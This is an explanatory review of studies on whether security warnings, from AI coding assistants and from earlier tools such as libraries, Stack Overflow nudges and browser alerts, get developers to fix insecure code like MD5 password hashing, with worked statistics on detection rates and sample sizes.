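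A warning also makes sense when a developer's code has a flaw but the developer asked about something else, as in the Stack Overflow questions. Rewriting that code without permission could break other parts of the program.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) describes an app whose login function never checked the password. The code had a TODO comment to add the check once the users table had a password field. The comment was accurate, but an agent that builds a whole app could have added both the field and the check.

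The best argument for warning about a flaw instead of fixing it is that the model may be wrong. When Tony and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for secure code, in one task it hashed data that it was only supposed to copy. A mistaken fix can stop a program from working, which is worse than the few minutes a developer loses to a mistaken warning. A model could therefore fix the flaws it identifies with high confidence and warn about the rest, provided that its confidence reliably predicts whether it is right.

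*SecReason* (2026) found that 13.2% to 35.6% of working answers on one benchmark failed security tests. Warning developers doesn't help if an agent runs its code before anyone looks at it. The paper proposes warning the model while it is still producing the answer, so that it can repair the code before it runs.

### What a developer can infer from a warning or from silence

Suppose that an assistant writes 100 snippets of code and 40 of them are vulnerable. It attaches a specific warning to 40% of the vulnerable snippets, which was GPT-4's best rate in the study by Sajadi and colleagues, and also warns about 10% of the secure ones. The 10% is an assumption, because the Stack Overflow experiment used only vulnerable code and so couldn't measure false alarms.

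| | Vulnerable | Sound | Total | Share vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific warning | 16 | 6 | 22 | 73% |
| No warning | 24 | 54 | 78 | 31% |
| Generic notice on everything | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |

Before the developer reads any notice, a given snippet has a 40% chance of being vulnerable. A specific warning raises that chance to 73%, and the absence of one lowers it to 31%. A generic notice leaves it at 40% for every snippet, so it can't help the developer decide which snippet to check first.

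In general, let *p* be the share of code that is vulnerable, *d* the share of vulnerable code that gets a warning, and *f* the share of sound code that gets one. Then:

- the share of warned code that is vulnerable is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)
- the share of unwarned code that is vulnerable is *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

If *d* equals *f*, both formulas reduce to *p*. The warning may name a CWE and recommend a fix, but it is no better a guide to whether the code is vulnerable than a generic notice would be. *d* and *f* are nearly equal for a model that gives almost every vulnerable function and its corrected version the same verdict, as the models Wiryadi tested did.

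The results change a good deal with the assumptions:

| Code that is vulnerable | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Vulnerable if warned | Vulnerable if not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 10% | 73% | 31% |
| 40% | 15% | 10% | 50% | 39% |
| 40% | 70% | 10% | 82% | 18% |
| 40% | 70% | 40% | 54% | 25% |
| 12% | 40% | 10% | 35% | 8% |

At a detection rate of 15%, close to that of the three older models on altered code, a missing warning is almost no evidence that the code is secure. At 70%, about the rate at which current agents recognised their own flaws, it is better evidence, but nearly one in five snippets without a warning is still vulnerable. The last row assumes that 12% of code is vulnerable, the share of AI-attributed GitHub files in which Schreiber and Tippe detected a weakness. About two thirds of the warnings in that row would be false alarms, even though the assistant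 is no less accurate than in the first row.

Whether the warnings help overall depends on what the developer would have done without them. In the first example, a developer who would have checked nothing can now find up to 16 vulnerable snippets. A developer with time to check 22 snippets finds 16 by following the warnings, compared with about 9 by choosing at random. But a developer who used to check all 100 and now checks only those with a warning misses 24 vulnerable snippets that they might have caught.

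The absence of a warning is also more informative for some weaknesses than for others. The older models warned about nearly a third of hard-coded passwords but almost no path traversal, so a missing warning was weak evidence that a snippet had no hard-coded password and almost no evidence that it handled file names safely. Morkonda and colleagues found 995 vulnerabilities in 567 snippets, so even when a warning is correct, a developer who fixes the vulnerability it names may well leave another in place. An assistant could reduce the ambiguity by listing the weaknesses it had checked for, though that would give the developer more to read.

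## Experiments in which developers were warned about insecure AI suggestions

In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Serafini, Yardim and Naiakshina (2025) tested whether developers act on a correct warning. They gave 76 freelance developers a password storage task. In three of the four conditions, the developers used an assistant manipulated to suggest MD5. Of the developers who were notified that the assistant's suggestion was insecure, 32% still accepted a weak suggestion.

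### An assistant that gives bad advice on purpose

Warnings are hard to test with an ordinary assistant because it may write secure code, leaving nothing to warn about. Serafini and colleagues avoided this problem by using an assistant that resembled ChatGPT but recommended MD5, so all its users faced the same flaw.

Oh and colleagues (2023) had already used a similar method with 30 professional developers in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*. Those who used a poisoned ChatGPT-like tool included insecure code more often than those who used a code completion tool or no tool.

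Serafini and colleagues added three interventions that might protect developers from insecure AI suggestions: security prompts, warnings about those suggestions, and password storage guidelines from OWASP and from NIST, the US standards agency. According to the paper's abstract, all three improved security awareness. The developers still trusted AI-generated code a great deal, even when it was insecure. Those who accepted an insecure suggestion after a notice believed it was secure, and often said they were confident in their choice.

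So the 32% had received the warning but either didn't understand it or didn't believe it, rather than knowingly cutting corners to save time. The mistake is easy to make because MD5 output looks scrambled, and a developer who has learned that passwords should be "hashed" can reasonably think MD5 is enough. A warning that explains how quickly an attacker can guess passwords from MD5 hashes might correct the mistake better than one that only calls MD5 insecure, though the abstract reports no comparison of wordings.

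In some ways, the experiment's conditions favored the warning. MD5 is unsuitable for passwords, so the warning was never a false alarm, and a single task gave developers little time to get used to it. In daily work, developers would see some false alarms and many repeated warnings.

### Why 32% is not an effect size

An effect size compares developers who got a warning with similar developers who didn't, and the 32% describes only the first group. For example, if 19 developers got the warning, six of them accepting MD5 would be 32%. If 15 of 19 unwarned developers accepted it, the warning would have had a large effect, cutting acceptance from 79% to 32%. If seven did, the groups would differ by only one developer. If four did, the warned developers would have done worse.

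Some of the other 68% would have rejected MD5 without any warning because they already knew it was unsuitable, so 68% is not the warning's success rate.

The abstract doesn't report what share of developers accepted the MD5 suggestion when they received no intervention. This rate can't be calculated from the condition without the manipulated assistant, since nobody in that group saw the suggestion. The abstract lists three conditions with the assistant and three interventions. If each of those conditions included an intervention, the rate can't be calculated from any group in the experiment.

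The 32% is also imprecise. The abstract doesn't give the number of developers who received a notice, and 6 of 19, 12 of 38 and 18 of 57 all round to 32%. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 54% with 19 developers, and from about 21% to 44% with 57. The result is good evidence that some developers accept a flaw after a notice about it, but the share who do so remains uncertain.

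### What 76 developers can reveal

Even with an unwarned group to compare against, an experiment of this size can detect only very large effects. Four equal groups would have 19 developers each. If about half of them accept the insecure code, this formula approximates the smallest difference between two groups that has an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance:

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 19) ≈ 0.45

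The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce between two groups of 19. For the experiment to detect a warning's effect reliably, the warning would have to cut acceptance by about 45 percentage points, from roughly 72% to 27%, which is eight to nine developers out of 19.

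Because the group size is under a square root, halving the detectable difference takes four times as many people:

| Developers in each group | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of significance |
|---|---|
| 19 | 45 percentage points |
| 53 | 27 points |
| 100 | 20 points |
| 400 | 10 points |

The second row is the group size that Jost and colleagues used in their Gemini experiment.

A warning that lowered acceptance by 20 percentage points would be worthwhile because warnings are so easy to display. An experiment with 19 developers per group would have roughly a one in four chance of detecting that effect. Researchers who compare all four groups with each other also have to correct for making six comparisons, because each one adds another chance of a false positive. With the strictest common correction, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect rises from 45 points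 to about 56.

Experiments with small groups can overestimate an effect as well as miss it. With 19 participants per group, the measured difference must be at least 32 percentage points to be statistically significant. If a warning's true effect were 15 points, any significant benefit measured in an experiment of this size would be at least twice the true effect.

These figures apply to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a developer accepted MD5. A study that uses a graded security score can detect somewhat smaller effects because the score also reflects partial improvements.

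### One sentence asking for secure storage

A second experiment, involving three members of the same research group, tested the effect of a request made before the developer starts work. The task originated in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2017), in which students wrote the registration code for a website. The researchers told one group that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks and asked the other to store passwords securely. Nobody in the first group thought the task needed a secure solution.

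Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated the task with AI assistants available. In the larger of their two studies, run between February and June 2024, they randomly assigned 80 freelancers to four groups of 20. One group got no extra instruction. A second read "Please use an AI Tool of your choice", a third read "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely", and the fourth read both. Everyone could use any source on the internet, including AI assistants, which 46 of the 80 reported using.

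The researchers scored each solution from 0 to 7. Developers earned points for hashing the password, using a salt that was random and long enough, producing a hash of at least 160 bits, repeating the calculation many times to slow down an attacker, and using a memory-hard function, which makes large-scale guessing harder by requiring a lot of memory. The MD5 registration function would score 1. Unsalted SHA-256, which is newer than MD5 but also fast, scores 2. Bcrypt with ordinary settings scores 6, which the researchers treat as the industry standard, and only memory-hard functions such as Argon2 can score 7.

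| Instruction | Mean score, first submission (median) | Readable passwords, first submission | At least 6 points, first submission | Mean score, final submission (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 (0) | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5.2 (6) |
| Use AI | 0.3 (0) | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3.4 (2) |
| Store securely | 4.0 (5.8) | 3 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 4.6 (6) |
| Use AI and store securely | 3.3 (3.5) | 6 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 3.9 (5.5) |

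"Readable" covers plain text and Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. (The paper's text gives seven such submissions in the last group, but its results for individual participants show six, which also fits its total of 41.) The final scores are higher because the researchers sent readable passwords back for revision.

A one-sentence request for secure storage made a big difference. Of the 40 developers who did not get the request, 32 submitted code that stored passwords in readable form, compared with 9 of the 40 who did. The request raised the mean score by 2.7 points among developers without the AI instruction and by 3.0 points among those with it. Both differences were significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.006 and p = 0.002). The first has a rank-biserial correlation of 0.53. This means that if each developer who got only the security request were paired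 with each one who got no instruction, the percentage of pairs in which the developer with the request scored higher would be 53 points above the percentage in which that developer scored lower.

This effect is large enough to detect with groups of 20. Yardim and colleagues had planned for very large effects, based on earlier password studies and a small study of their own. The sample is less suited to showing that two groups are equal. They conclude that the instruction to use AI did not weaken the security request, but developers who got both scored 0.7 points lower than those who got only the request. That gap may well be due to chance, but 40 people are too few to rule out a moderate loss.

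It is also unclear how much the assistants themselves helped. In the group with both instructions, developers who used AI scored significantly higher than those who didn't. But the researchers had told everyone in that group to use AI, so the seven who didn't had ignored that instruction, and six of them also ignored the other one, at least in their first submission. They may simply have read the task less carefully. The paper also attributes part of the improvement over a 2019 experiment to AI, but the freelancers in that experiment were recruited on a different website. In the group with no instructions, three of the four developers who stored passwords well did so without AI.

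Developers often don't do what they say they would do. Of the 40 developers who got the security request, 31 said they would have stored the passwords securely without it. In the two groups without the request, six of 40 hashed the passwords in their first submission. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so most of the 31 were probably wrong. Developers' answers to a questionnaire about whether they needed a security notice would be unreliable for the same reason.

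Many developers still wrote insecure code when asked to store passwords securely. Only 19 of the 40 who got this request met the industry standard at the first attempt. Eight used a fast hash that they ran only once, usually without a salt. One of these eight knew that the passwords had to be secure and had asked ChatGPT for help, but submitted code that used MD5. About half of all 80 participants held misconceptions that a request for secure storage doesn't correct, such as believing that an insecure algorithm protects passwords, although on average they rated their knowledge of password storage at 5.3 out of 7.

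### Security advice that developers left out

In the smaller study, 21 computer science students did the same task in a laboratory in late 2023 while the researchers recorded their screens. Only eight got password storage to work, and each group had only five or six students, so the scores mean little. The recordings are more useful because they show what happened when ChatGPT mentioned security in the middle of an answer about something else, which is close to an unrequested security notice.

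One student, who was told to use AI but was told nothing about security, asked ChatGPT about password validation. ChatGPT recommended BCrypt among its suggestions for making the program work. The student adopted every suggestion except BCrypt, and later told the interviewer that they had been unaware of security. The researchers think the student read the advice and chose not to follow it, but the student may have skimmed past it. Another student, whose instructions did ask for secure storage, got unrequested advice to hash and salt the passwords. That student kept trying to get the program to run but never succeeded.

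Persistent advice sometimes worked. A third student had never heard of salting but added a salt after ChatGPT kept bringing it up.

Two other students wanted to follow ChatGPT's good advice to use BCrypt but gave up because of the work involved, since Java needs an external library for it. One asked for a solution in "pure Java", and the other, after failing to import BCrypt, wrote "I cannot add libraries. How would I hash a password". Both got code that used SHA-256, with a salt for the first student and without one for the second, who scored 2 points.

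A correct warning can fail if the developer can't install the fix. The student understood the advice and tried to follow it, but the fix didn't install. ChatGPT could have offered PBKDF2, a slower method that comes with Java and that another student in the same group used to score 5.5. A specific warning is more useful if the fix it names works in the existing project. The specific comment above the MD5 line recommends Argon2, which needs an extra Python package, so some developers could get stuck in the same way.

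Yardim and colleagues suggest that future research study AI-generated warnings that appear when a developer makes an insecure request or asks for a fallback like this one. That would be a good time for a warning because the developer is making the decision and has just revealed the obstacle. These warnings would also be much rarer than a notice on every piece of code, so developers would have less chance to get used to them.

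### Sending insecure code back

In the freelancer study, when a developer submitted code that stored passwords in readable form, the researchers sent it back and asked the developer to store them securely. They did this for 41 of the 80 developers, and 35 of those 41 submitted a new version.

- 19 of the 41 reached the industry standard of 6 points.
- Six scored 4 or 5.
- Eight used a fast hash without a salt, six of them SHA-256 and two MD5, and scored 1 or 2.
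- Eight ended with Base64 and scored 0. Six of these had declined to change anything.

The six who declined thought their passwords were already safe. Three said the passwords were "encrypted", one said the database had encrypted them, one said they were "encoded", and one said Base64 was secure. Like the developers who accepted MD5 in the study by Serafini and colleagues, they disagreed with the message because they misunderstood the technology. A message explaining that anyone can turn Base64 back into the original password would have given them a reason to reconsider.

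The researchers assigned developers to groups at random, so asking for security at the start can be fairly compared with sending back insecure submissions afterward. Of the 40 developers who were not asked for security at the start, 20 had reached the industry standard by the end, after the researchers had sent back submissions that stored passwords in readable form. Of the 40 who were asked at the start, 19 reached the standard with their first submission. The two methods worked about equally well in this experiment, but with only 40 developers per group, it could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

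The result offers only limited support for warnings in code comments. The message came from a paying client after a person had looked in the database and found readable passwords, and the developer had to respond or openly decline. A code comment lacks the client's authority, and the developer can hand in the work without reading it. The message also went only to developers whose code had this flaw, so there were no false alarms. An automated check that blocks a merge until someone fixes the problem is much closer to what the researchers did.

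### Asking before or warning afterwards

Asking developers for secure code before they start has practical advantages over warning them later. Nobody has to detect a flaw first, so the request can't be a false alarm, and there is no finished code to rewrite. The request can also change what developers ask the assistant for. In the study by Yardim and colleagues, some participants pasted the sentence asking for secure code into their prompts, and others reworded it. Developers who weren't given the sentence mostly asked for code that worked.

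However, the request has to be specific enough to affect the prompt. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers did security-related programming tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, knowing that the researchers would assess security. Only a few explicitly considered security when they used Copilot, and nobody wrote a fully secure solution in either condition. Many didn't realise that their final code was insecure.

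The tasks were different from password storage and the standard was stricter, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The instructions also differed. One study told developers what to protect: "Ensure that the user password is stored securely." The other announced only that security counted, so developers had to work out where the risk was, as they would with a generic notice.

A team can also combine a request beforehand with a message afterwards, and the freelancer study gives a rough idea of how much the message adds. Half of the developers got the security request at the start and had their work sent back if the passwords were readable. Of these 40, 22 met the industry standard by the end, three more than with the request alone. The gain was small partly because the eight developers who had used a fast hash got no message, although their code also needed fixing.

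A specific warning should be most useful to those eight developers. They knew that security mattered and had tried to provide it, so another reminder to be careful would have added nothing. They needed to learn that a single round of MD5 or SHA-256 is too fast to protect passwords, and what to use instead. But they may be hard to convince, because the developers who accepted MD5 despite a notice also believed it was secure.

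## Experiments with security warnings in other programming tools

Before AI assistants were common, researchers tested whether a specific warning could get developers to fix insecure code they had written themselves. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) modified PyCrypto, a Python encryption library, to print a warning whenever a program used one of its weak functions. Developers secured 8 of the 11 solutions that triggered a warning. Developers using the unmodified library wrote 22 solutions that would have triggered one, and secured only one of them.

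### A library that prints a warning

The modified library checked certain calls while the program ran. If a call set up a weak cipher or hash function, a message with seven parts appeared in the terminal:

1. a flashing red symbol and the word "WARNING"
2. the cause, such as "You are using the weak encryption algorithm RC4"
3. the file, the line number and the line itself
4. the possible consequences, such as disclosure of the data
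5. replacement code
6. instructions for turning the warning off
7. links to further guidance

The list includes all four parts of an effective warning described by Wogalter and colleagues, and adds the location, a way to turn the warning off, and links.

The researchers emailed 38,533 contributors to Python projects on GitHub, offered no payment, and got usable results from 53 participants. Nearly all were professionals, with almost 16 years of experience on average. Each was randomly assigned the ordinary or the modified library and given two tasks. The first was to create an encryption key and store it in a password-protected file, and the second was to encrypt a piece of text. The instructions described an app for volunteers whose devices might be "confiscated and hacked", so everyone had a reason to think about security.

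According to the paper's abstract, 73% of the participants who received the advice fixed their code. That is 8 of 11 solutions, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 43% to 90%. Developers who saw a warning were also, according to the paper, 15 times as likely to reach secure code. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01, Fisher's exact test), but a regression that controlled for the task and the developer's experience was inconclusive (odds ratio 4.7, confidence interval 0.04 to 492). So a warning like this can work, but the experiment gives little idea of how often. The other three solutions (27%) stayed insecure, which is close to the 32% of notified developers who accepted a weak suggestion in the experiment by Serafini and colleagues.

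Everyone who got a warning noticed it. In the encryption task, seven people got one. One tried to turn it off, another ignored it, and five changed their code. Two of the five used the replacement code unchanged. The other three switched to AES, the cipher the warning recommended, but ran it in a different mode that was also secure. Two of these three seemed to have had trouble getting the suggested code to work. The replacement code apparently helped even developers who didn't copy it, because it named a secure algorithm.

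Of the 115 people who started with the modified library, 90 dropped out, compared with 34 of the 62 who started with the ordinary one. Only five of the 90 had seen a warning, so warnings can't explain most of that gap. But those five could noticeably change the success rate, which is based on only 11 people. If all five left their code insecure, the rate falls from 8 of 11 to 8 of 16, which is still far better than 1 of 22.

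The warnings also applied to only 24 of the 44 insecure solutions across both groups. The modified library had no warning for a fixed initialization vector, for example, which should be random so that the same text encrypts differently each time. It also had no warnings for asymmetric encryption, which uses separate keys to encrypt and decrypt data. Four participants with the modified library chose this method. Of the solutions written with the modified library, 50.7% were secure, compared with 26.9% of those written with the ordinary one.

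A library can detect which function a program calls but not what the program is for. When a program used MD5, the modified PyCrypto recommended SHA-512. That would be bad advice for the registration function, because SHA-512 is also too fast to protect passwords. Gorski and colleagues argue that their warnings had no false positives, since a weak method is weak even when a developer chooses it on purpose. This claim is hard to accept for MD5, which still has harmless uses outside security.

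The warning had no significant effect on whether the code worked or on how usable developers found the library. This is only mildly reassuring, because just one of the ten usability questions was about error messages and few people had seen a warning. The effect on awareness was mixed. In the encryption task, everyone who saw a warning judged the security of their own solution correctly, compared with 66% of developers who used the ordinary library and wrote code that would have triggered a warning. In the key storage task, the group with the ordinary library did better, with 100% judging correctly compared with 73%.

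### Security nudges on Stack Overflow

Accepting an AI suggestion is more like copying code from a website than writing your own. In *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to tell secure from insecure encryption examples on Stack Overflow, and used it to add "nudges" to the site. A nudge steers people towards one choice without removing the others.

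The paper describes five measures. Simplification meant building everything into a site that developers already use, so that they had nothing to install. The warning was a box around an insecure example, with a note under each insecure line. The recommendations appeared below it as a list of links to similar examples with stronger encryption. The reminder appeared when a developer copied insecure code, and blurred the rest of the page. A new default put posts with only secure examples at the top of the search results. Recommendations were nearly always possible because, by the network's own classification, 99.4% of the insecure examples had a secure alternative on the site that served the same purpose.

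The researchers tested the system on 27 people, mostly students. Participants had an hour for five tasks and could look for help only on Stack Overflow. Sixteen saw the site with the nudges, and the other 11 saw it without them.

| Task | Secure solutions with nudges | Secure solutions without nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a cipher | 86.7% | 81.8% |
| Generate an encryption key | 84.6% | 40.0% |
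| Accept only one server's certificate | 76.9% | 33.3% |
| Create an initialization vector | 46.2% | Lower, but not significantly |
| Choose a version of TLS, which encrypts web traffic | 38.5% | Lower, but not significantly |

Across all five tasks, the group with nudges wrote significantly more secure code (p < 0.01), and their code worked about as often as the other group's. The paper reports p < 0.001 for the key and certificate tasks taken separately, which looks too strong. Judging by the percentages, each task had at most 13 solutions with nudges and 10 without, and an ordinary chi-square test on those numbers gives p-values of about 0.03 and 0.04.

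The data on what participants copied is more directly relevant to code comments. Everyone in the nudged group saw warnings beside the code, yet both groups copied 27 insecure examples for every 100 secure ones. After copying, the nudged participants tended to discard the insecure code and look for something else, while the others pasted it in. Fischer and colleagues think the reminder was the likely cause, because it appeared at the moment of copying. No group saw the warnings without the reminder, so the experiment can't confirm this. The recommendation links had little effect, as participants clicked them 22 times and pasted code from the linked pages only four times.

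The nudges did not always work. In the TLS task, every insecure solution in the nudged group came from code that the site had clearly marked as insecure. In the initialization vector task, four people reused insecure code that the network had wrongly marked as recommended. The rest of the insecure solutions unsafely combined parts of two correctly recommended examples. The label on recommended code meant only that the system had found no common encryption problems, but people still relied on it, as they might rely on the absence of a warning in an AI assistant's answer.

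### Warnings in the editor and in scanner reports

A warning can also appear while the developer is still typing. *A Stitch in Time* (Nguyen, Wermke and colleagues, 2017) introduced FixDroid, a plugin for Google's Android Studio editor that looks for 13 security mistakes. It highlights the insecure code and puts a symbol next to the line number. The researchers added the symbol because Android's existing checker highlighted security flaws in the same way as any other coding problem, and they feared that developers would learn to overlook both. Developers can hover over the highlighted code or the symbol to read an explanation, and for some mistakes they can click to replace the code. In a study of 39 developers and students, those with the plugin made fewer security errors.

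FixDroid also shows that a fix can become outdated. When an app turns a password into an encryption key, it repeats the calculation many times, as good password storage does. FixDroid's fix set the number of repetitions to 1,000, but a year later Gorski and colleagues counted anything below 10,000 as insecure. The makers of a plugin can release an update, but a comment already in somebody's file keeps the old number. A comment is safer if it recommends a function whose default settings the library's maintainers can raise, as the Argon2 line in the specific warning does.

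Static analysis tools have long produced specific warnings, but their reports can be hard to act on. For one C program, CodeQL gave the message "May return stack-allocated memory from pwd" with a line number and a short description of the rule, but no fix. In *Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports*, Mamede, Campos and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite such messages into reports with fixed sections on what the flaw is, where it is, why it matters, how an attacker could use it, how the data moves through the program, and how to repair the flaw.

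Each of the 25 participants, most of them graduate students, repaired three C programs of about 100 lines. They had a rewritten report for one program, CodeQL's report for another, and a report from Amazon's AI tool, AmazonQ, for the third. All the programs used memory that was no longer valid. Repairs took about 211 seconds with the rewritten reports and 316 seconds with CodeQL's, or 67% as long. Those figures are estimates from a statistical model and cover only correct repairs. The 211-second estimate has a standard error of 275, so the percentage is much less certain than it looks.

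Mamede and colleagues also conclude that the rewritten reports led to more correct repairs. The advantage over AmazonQ is clear, because nobody produced a correct repair with its reports. But AmazonQ had correctly detected the flaw in only one of the three programs, and none of its suggested fixes was right, so the difference reflects accuracy more than clear writing. The evidence for an advantage over CodeQL is weak. The paper's text is inconsistent with its results table about which kind of faulty repair became more common with CodeQL, and the effect is just under two standard errors from zero. Developers understood the flaw about equally well with either report. The rewritten reports contained a fix and CodeQL's did not, so the time saved may come from the fix alone.

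When asked what had helped them understand the flaw, nearly all participants chose its location, the plain-language explanation and the suggested fix. Only about seven of the 25 chose the CWE number. In the specific warning above the MD5 line, the sentence about stolen tables therefore probably helps developers more than "CWE-916", though the number takes up little space and lets a tool search for the comment.

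### Warnings that interrupt

Research on web browsers offers a cleaner test of whether a warning has to interrupt people. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, had 60 people buy cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the researchers sent them an email that claimed to come from the shop and linked to a fake login page. Some browsers blocked the page with an active warning, which people had to respond to before continuing. Internet Explorer also had a passive warning, a small box that recommended nothing and could only be dismissed.

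| Warning | Participants | Entered details on a fake page |
|---|---|---|
| Active, Firefox | 20 | 0 |
| Active, Internet Explorer | 20 | 9 |
| Passive, Internet Explorer | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

Of the people who saw an active warning, 79% heeded it. The passive warning was no more effective than no warning. It was also badly designed. It could take five seconds to appear and disappeared if the person was typing, so two participants never saw it. The researchers grouped people by the browser they already used rather than at random, but found no difference between the groups in age, gender or time spent online.

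Nine people got past Internet Explorer's active warning, so interrupting users was not enough on its own to stop them. Half of the Internet Explorer group said they had seen the warning before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. Internet Explorer used a similar page for expired website certificates, a much less serious problem, and people had learned to click through it. One said, "Oh, I always ignore those." Across the experiment, people who recognised a warning were more likely to ignore it (a correlation of 0.51).

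Two participants in a study by Egelman and colleagues never read the warning but stayed safe. They kept closing the window and clicking the link again, and after seeing the same page four or five times, they decided that the website was broken. The researchers call this failing safely. An unread warning in a code comment doesn't protect the developer in this way, because the insecure program keeps working.

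### How attention fades

Those browser users spent only about forty minutes in the laboratory, so their habits came mostly from earlier experience. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked habituation as it developed over three weeks. The researchers secretly ran an app store, and they asked students to use it to install and rank three apps every weekday on their own Android phones. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had been told to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and had passed a quiz on those four.

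The 102 students in the analysis saw fewer than five permission screens a day, but the share of dangerous apps they rejected still fell from 87% to 64%. At the end, they rated their concern about the dangerous permissions at 6.0 out of 7. Awareness can therefore stay high while behaviour gets worse, and a survey of developers who have worked with security notices for months could miss the decline completely.

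Only about a third of the screens listed a dangerous permission. The rest covered harmless ones, such as setting an alarm, so most screens gave the students no reason to stop. A generic notice on every piece of generated code would usually give developers no reason to stop either, and they would see it more often. The students saw about 71 screens in three weeks, while a developer who accepts 25 snippets a day would see that many notices in three days.

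Vance and colleagues gave some students a warning whose colours, symbols and animations kept changing. Adherence still fell in this group, but each additional warning reduced it by less than half as much as in the group whose warning always looked the same. People heeded the changing warnings "20 percent more of the time", according to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a summary from the researchers' university.

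Time away from warnings also helps people pay attention to them. In a companion experiment, participants looked at 260 warnings a day for five days while a scanner recorded their brain activity and a camera tracked their eyes. Their attention declined over the week but partly recovered overnight. This result favours showing warnings rarely rather than frequently.

Changing a warning's text may not be enough to regain people's attention. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which people dismissed the same message many times in quick succession. When the message's contents changed, only 14% noticed immediately. If an assistant starts every file with a standard notice and later puts a specific warning in the same place, many developers will probably skip it.

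### Which features a code comment can match

The warnings that improved developers' code were all triggered by a flaw in the code, appeared while the developer was working on that code, and offered a way to fix the flaw.

| Warning | Trigger | When the developer sees it | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified PyCrypto (Gorski and colleagues) | The program calls a weak function | When the program runs | Replacement code |
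| Stack Overflow nudges (Fischer and colleagues) | A neural network flags the example | While reading, and again on copying | Links to safer examples |
| FixDroid (Nguyen and colleagues) | A check finds one of 13 mistakes | While typing | One click, for some mistakes |
| Rewritten reports (Mamede and colleagues) | CodeQL flags the code | When starting a repair | Replacement code and an explanation |
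| Comment in generated code | A model or scanner finds a flaw | When somebody reads that line | Replacement code, if the assistant includes it |

No experiment removed one of these features while keeping the others, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

A comment can easily include a fix, and an AI assistant should be able to write a better fix than a library can. PyCrypto suggested SHA-512 for every program that used MD5. A model that has read the registration function can identify the text that the function hashes as a password and recommend Argon2, or PBKDF2 if the project can't add a package. It can also use the project's variable names, which might have spared some of PyCrypto's users from adapting the example.

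A specific warning can respond to a flaw if the detector finds it, but a generic notice does not depend on what is in the code. Detection was easier for the older tools because they looked for a short list of known mistakes, and a developer could at least know exactly what PyCrypto's list covered. A model can recognise many more kinds of flaw, but it is harder to predict which ones it will miss.

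Timing is the hardest to match. An assistant can write the comment at the right moment, while it generates the code, but the comment doesn't interrupt the developer. Neither did the passive browser warning or the box around the Stack Overflow examples, which people saw and copied from anyway. The tool around the code would have to interrupt the developer instead. For example, an editor could show a confirmation prompt when a developer accepts a suggestion that contains a specific warning.

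Another option is to write the warning as code instead of as a comment:

```python
import warnings

def register(username, password):
    warnings.warn("MD5 is too fast to protect passwords. "
                  "Use argon2.PasswordHasher().hash(password).")
    digest = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
    db.execute("INSERT INTO users VALUES (?, ?)", (username, digest))
```

This prints a message in the terminal when the function runs, much as the modified PyCrypto did, and anyone who copies the function to another project copies the message too. It would reach a developer who never opens the file but tests whether registration works. It wouldn't stop the program, and a developer could delete it as easily as a comment. If a coding agent runs the tests, the message appears in the agent's output, which a person may never read.

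## What developers say about security warnings

Experiments can show that a developer ignored a warning but seldom show why, so researchers have to ask developers for their reasons. Interviews and surveys also cover things that a short programming task leaves out, such as deadlines, company rules and who is supposed to fix a flaw.

For the paper *From Preventive to Reactive*, researchers interviewed 15 professional software engineers between November 2025 and January 2026, all with one to five years of experience. They watched 14 of them do a programming task after their interviews, using Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that runs in the terminal. The engineers could choose between writing code that updates a user's profile, setting up a new project, and repairing a function that mixed up different users' files. The instructions didn't mention security.

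The paper concludes that AI assistants lead developers to think about security when reviewing code instead of when writing it. A developer who writes a database query by hand can decide how to check the input while typing. With an assistant, the developer describes what the code should do, then checks the result for problems. One engineer said that "security considerations take a backseat in my head" and that he no longer read every line.

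In the coding sessions, most of the engineers didn't get to security at the review stage either. Only two of the 14 caught a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out. One noticed that the profile code took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anybody could edit anybody else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and it raised an attack he hadn't thought of. (The paper mostly reports that nobody put security in their first prompt, but one passage gives the figure as 12 of 14.)

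The study had no sessions without AI, so it can't show that assistants caused the change. Developers often left security until late even before AI assistants existed. In *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Danilova, Naiakshina and Smith, 2020), most of the students interviewed said they would turn to security once their program worked. The research setting may also have made the engineers less careful. One was satisfied with his result but said he wouldn't have been in his real job.

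### Warnings or a different workflow

Engineers who had just named common flaws in the interview still didn't mention them in their prompts, so *From Preventive to Reactive* looks for the cause in the tools and the workplace. Assistants are designed for users to describe what the code should do, and their output presents a login check no more tentatively than routine setup code. Some employers also push engineers to work quickly. The paper therefore recommends changing these "structural conditions rather than layering security warnings onto existing interaction patterns".

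By that standard, a warning comment from an assistant that otherwise works as before is just another layer.

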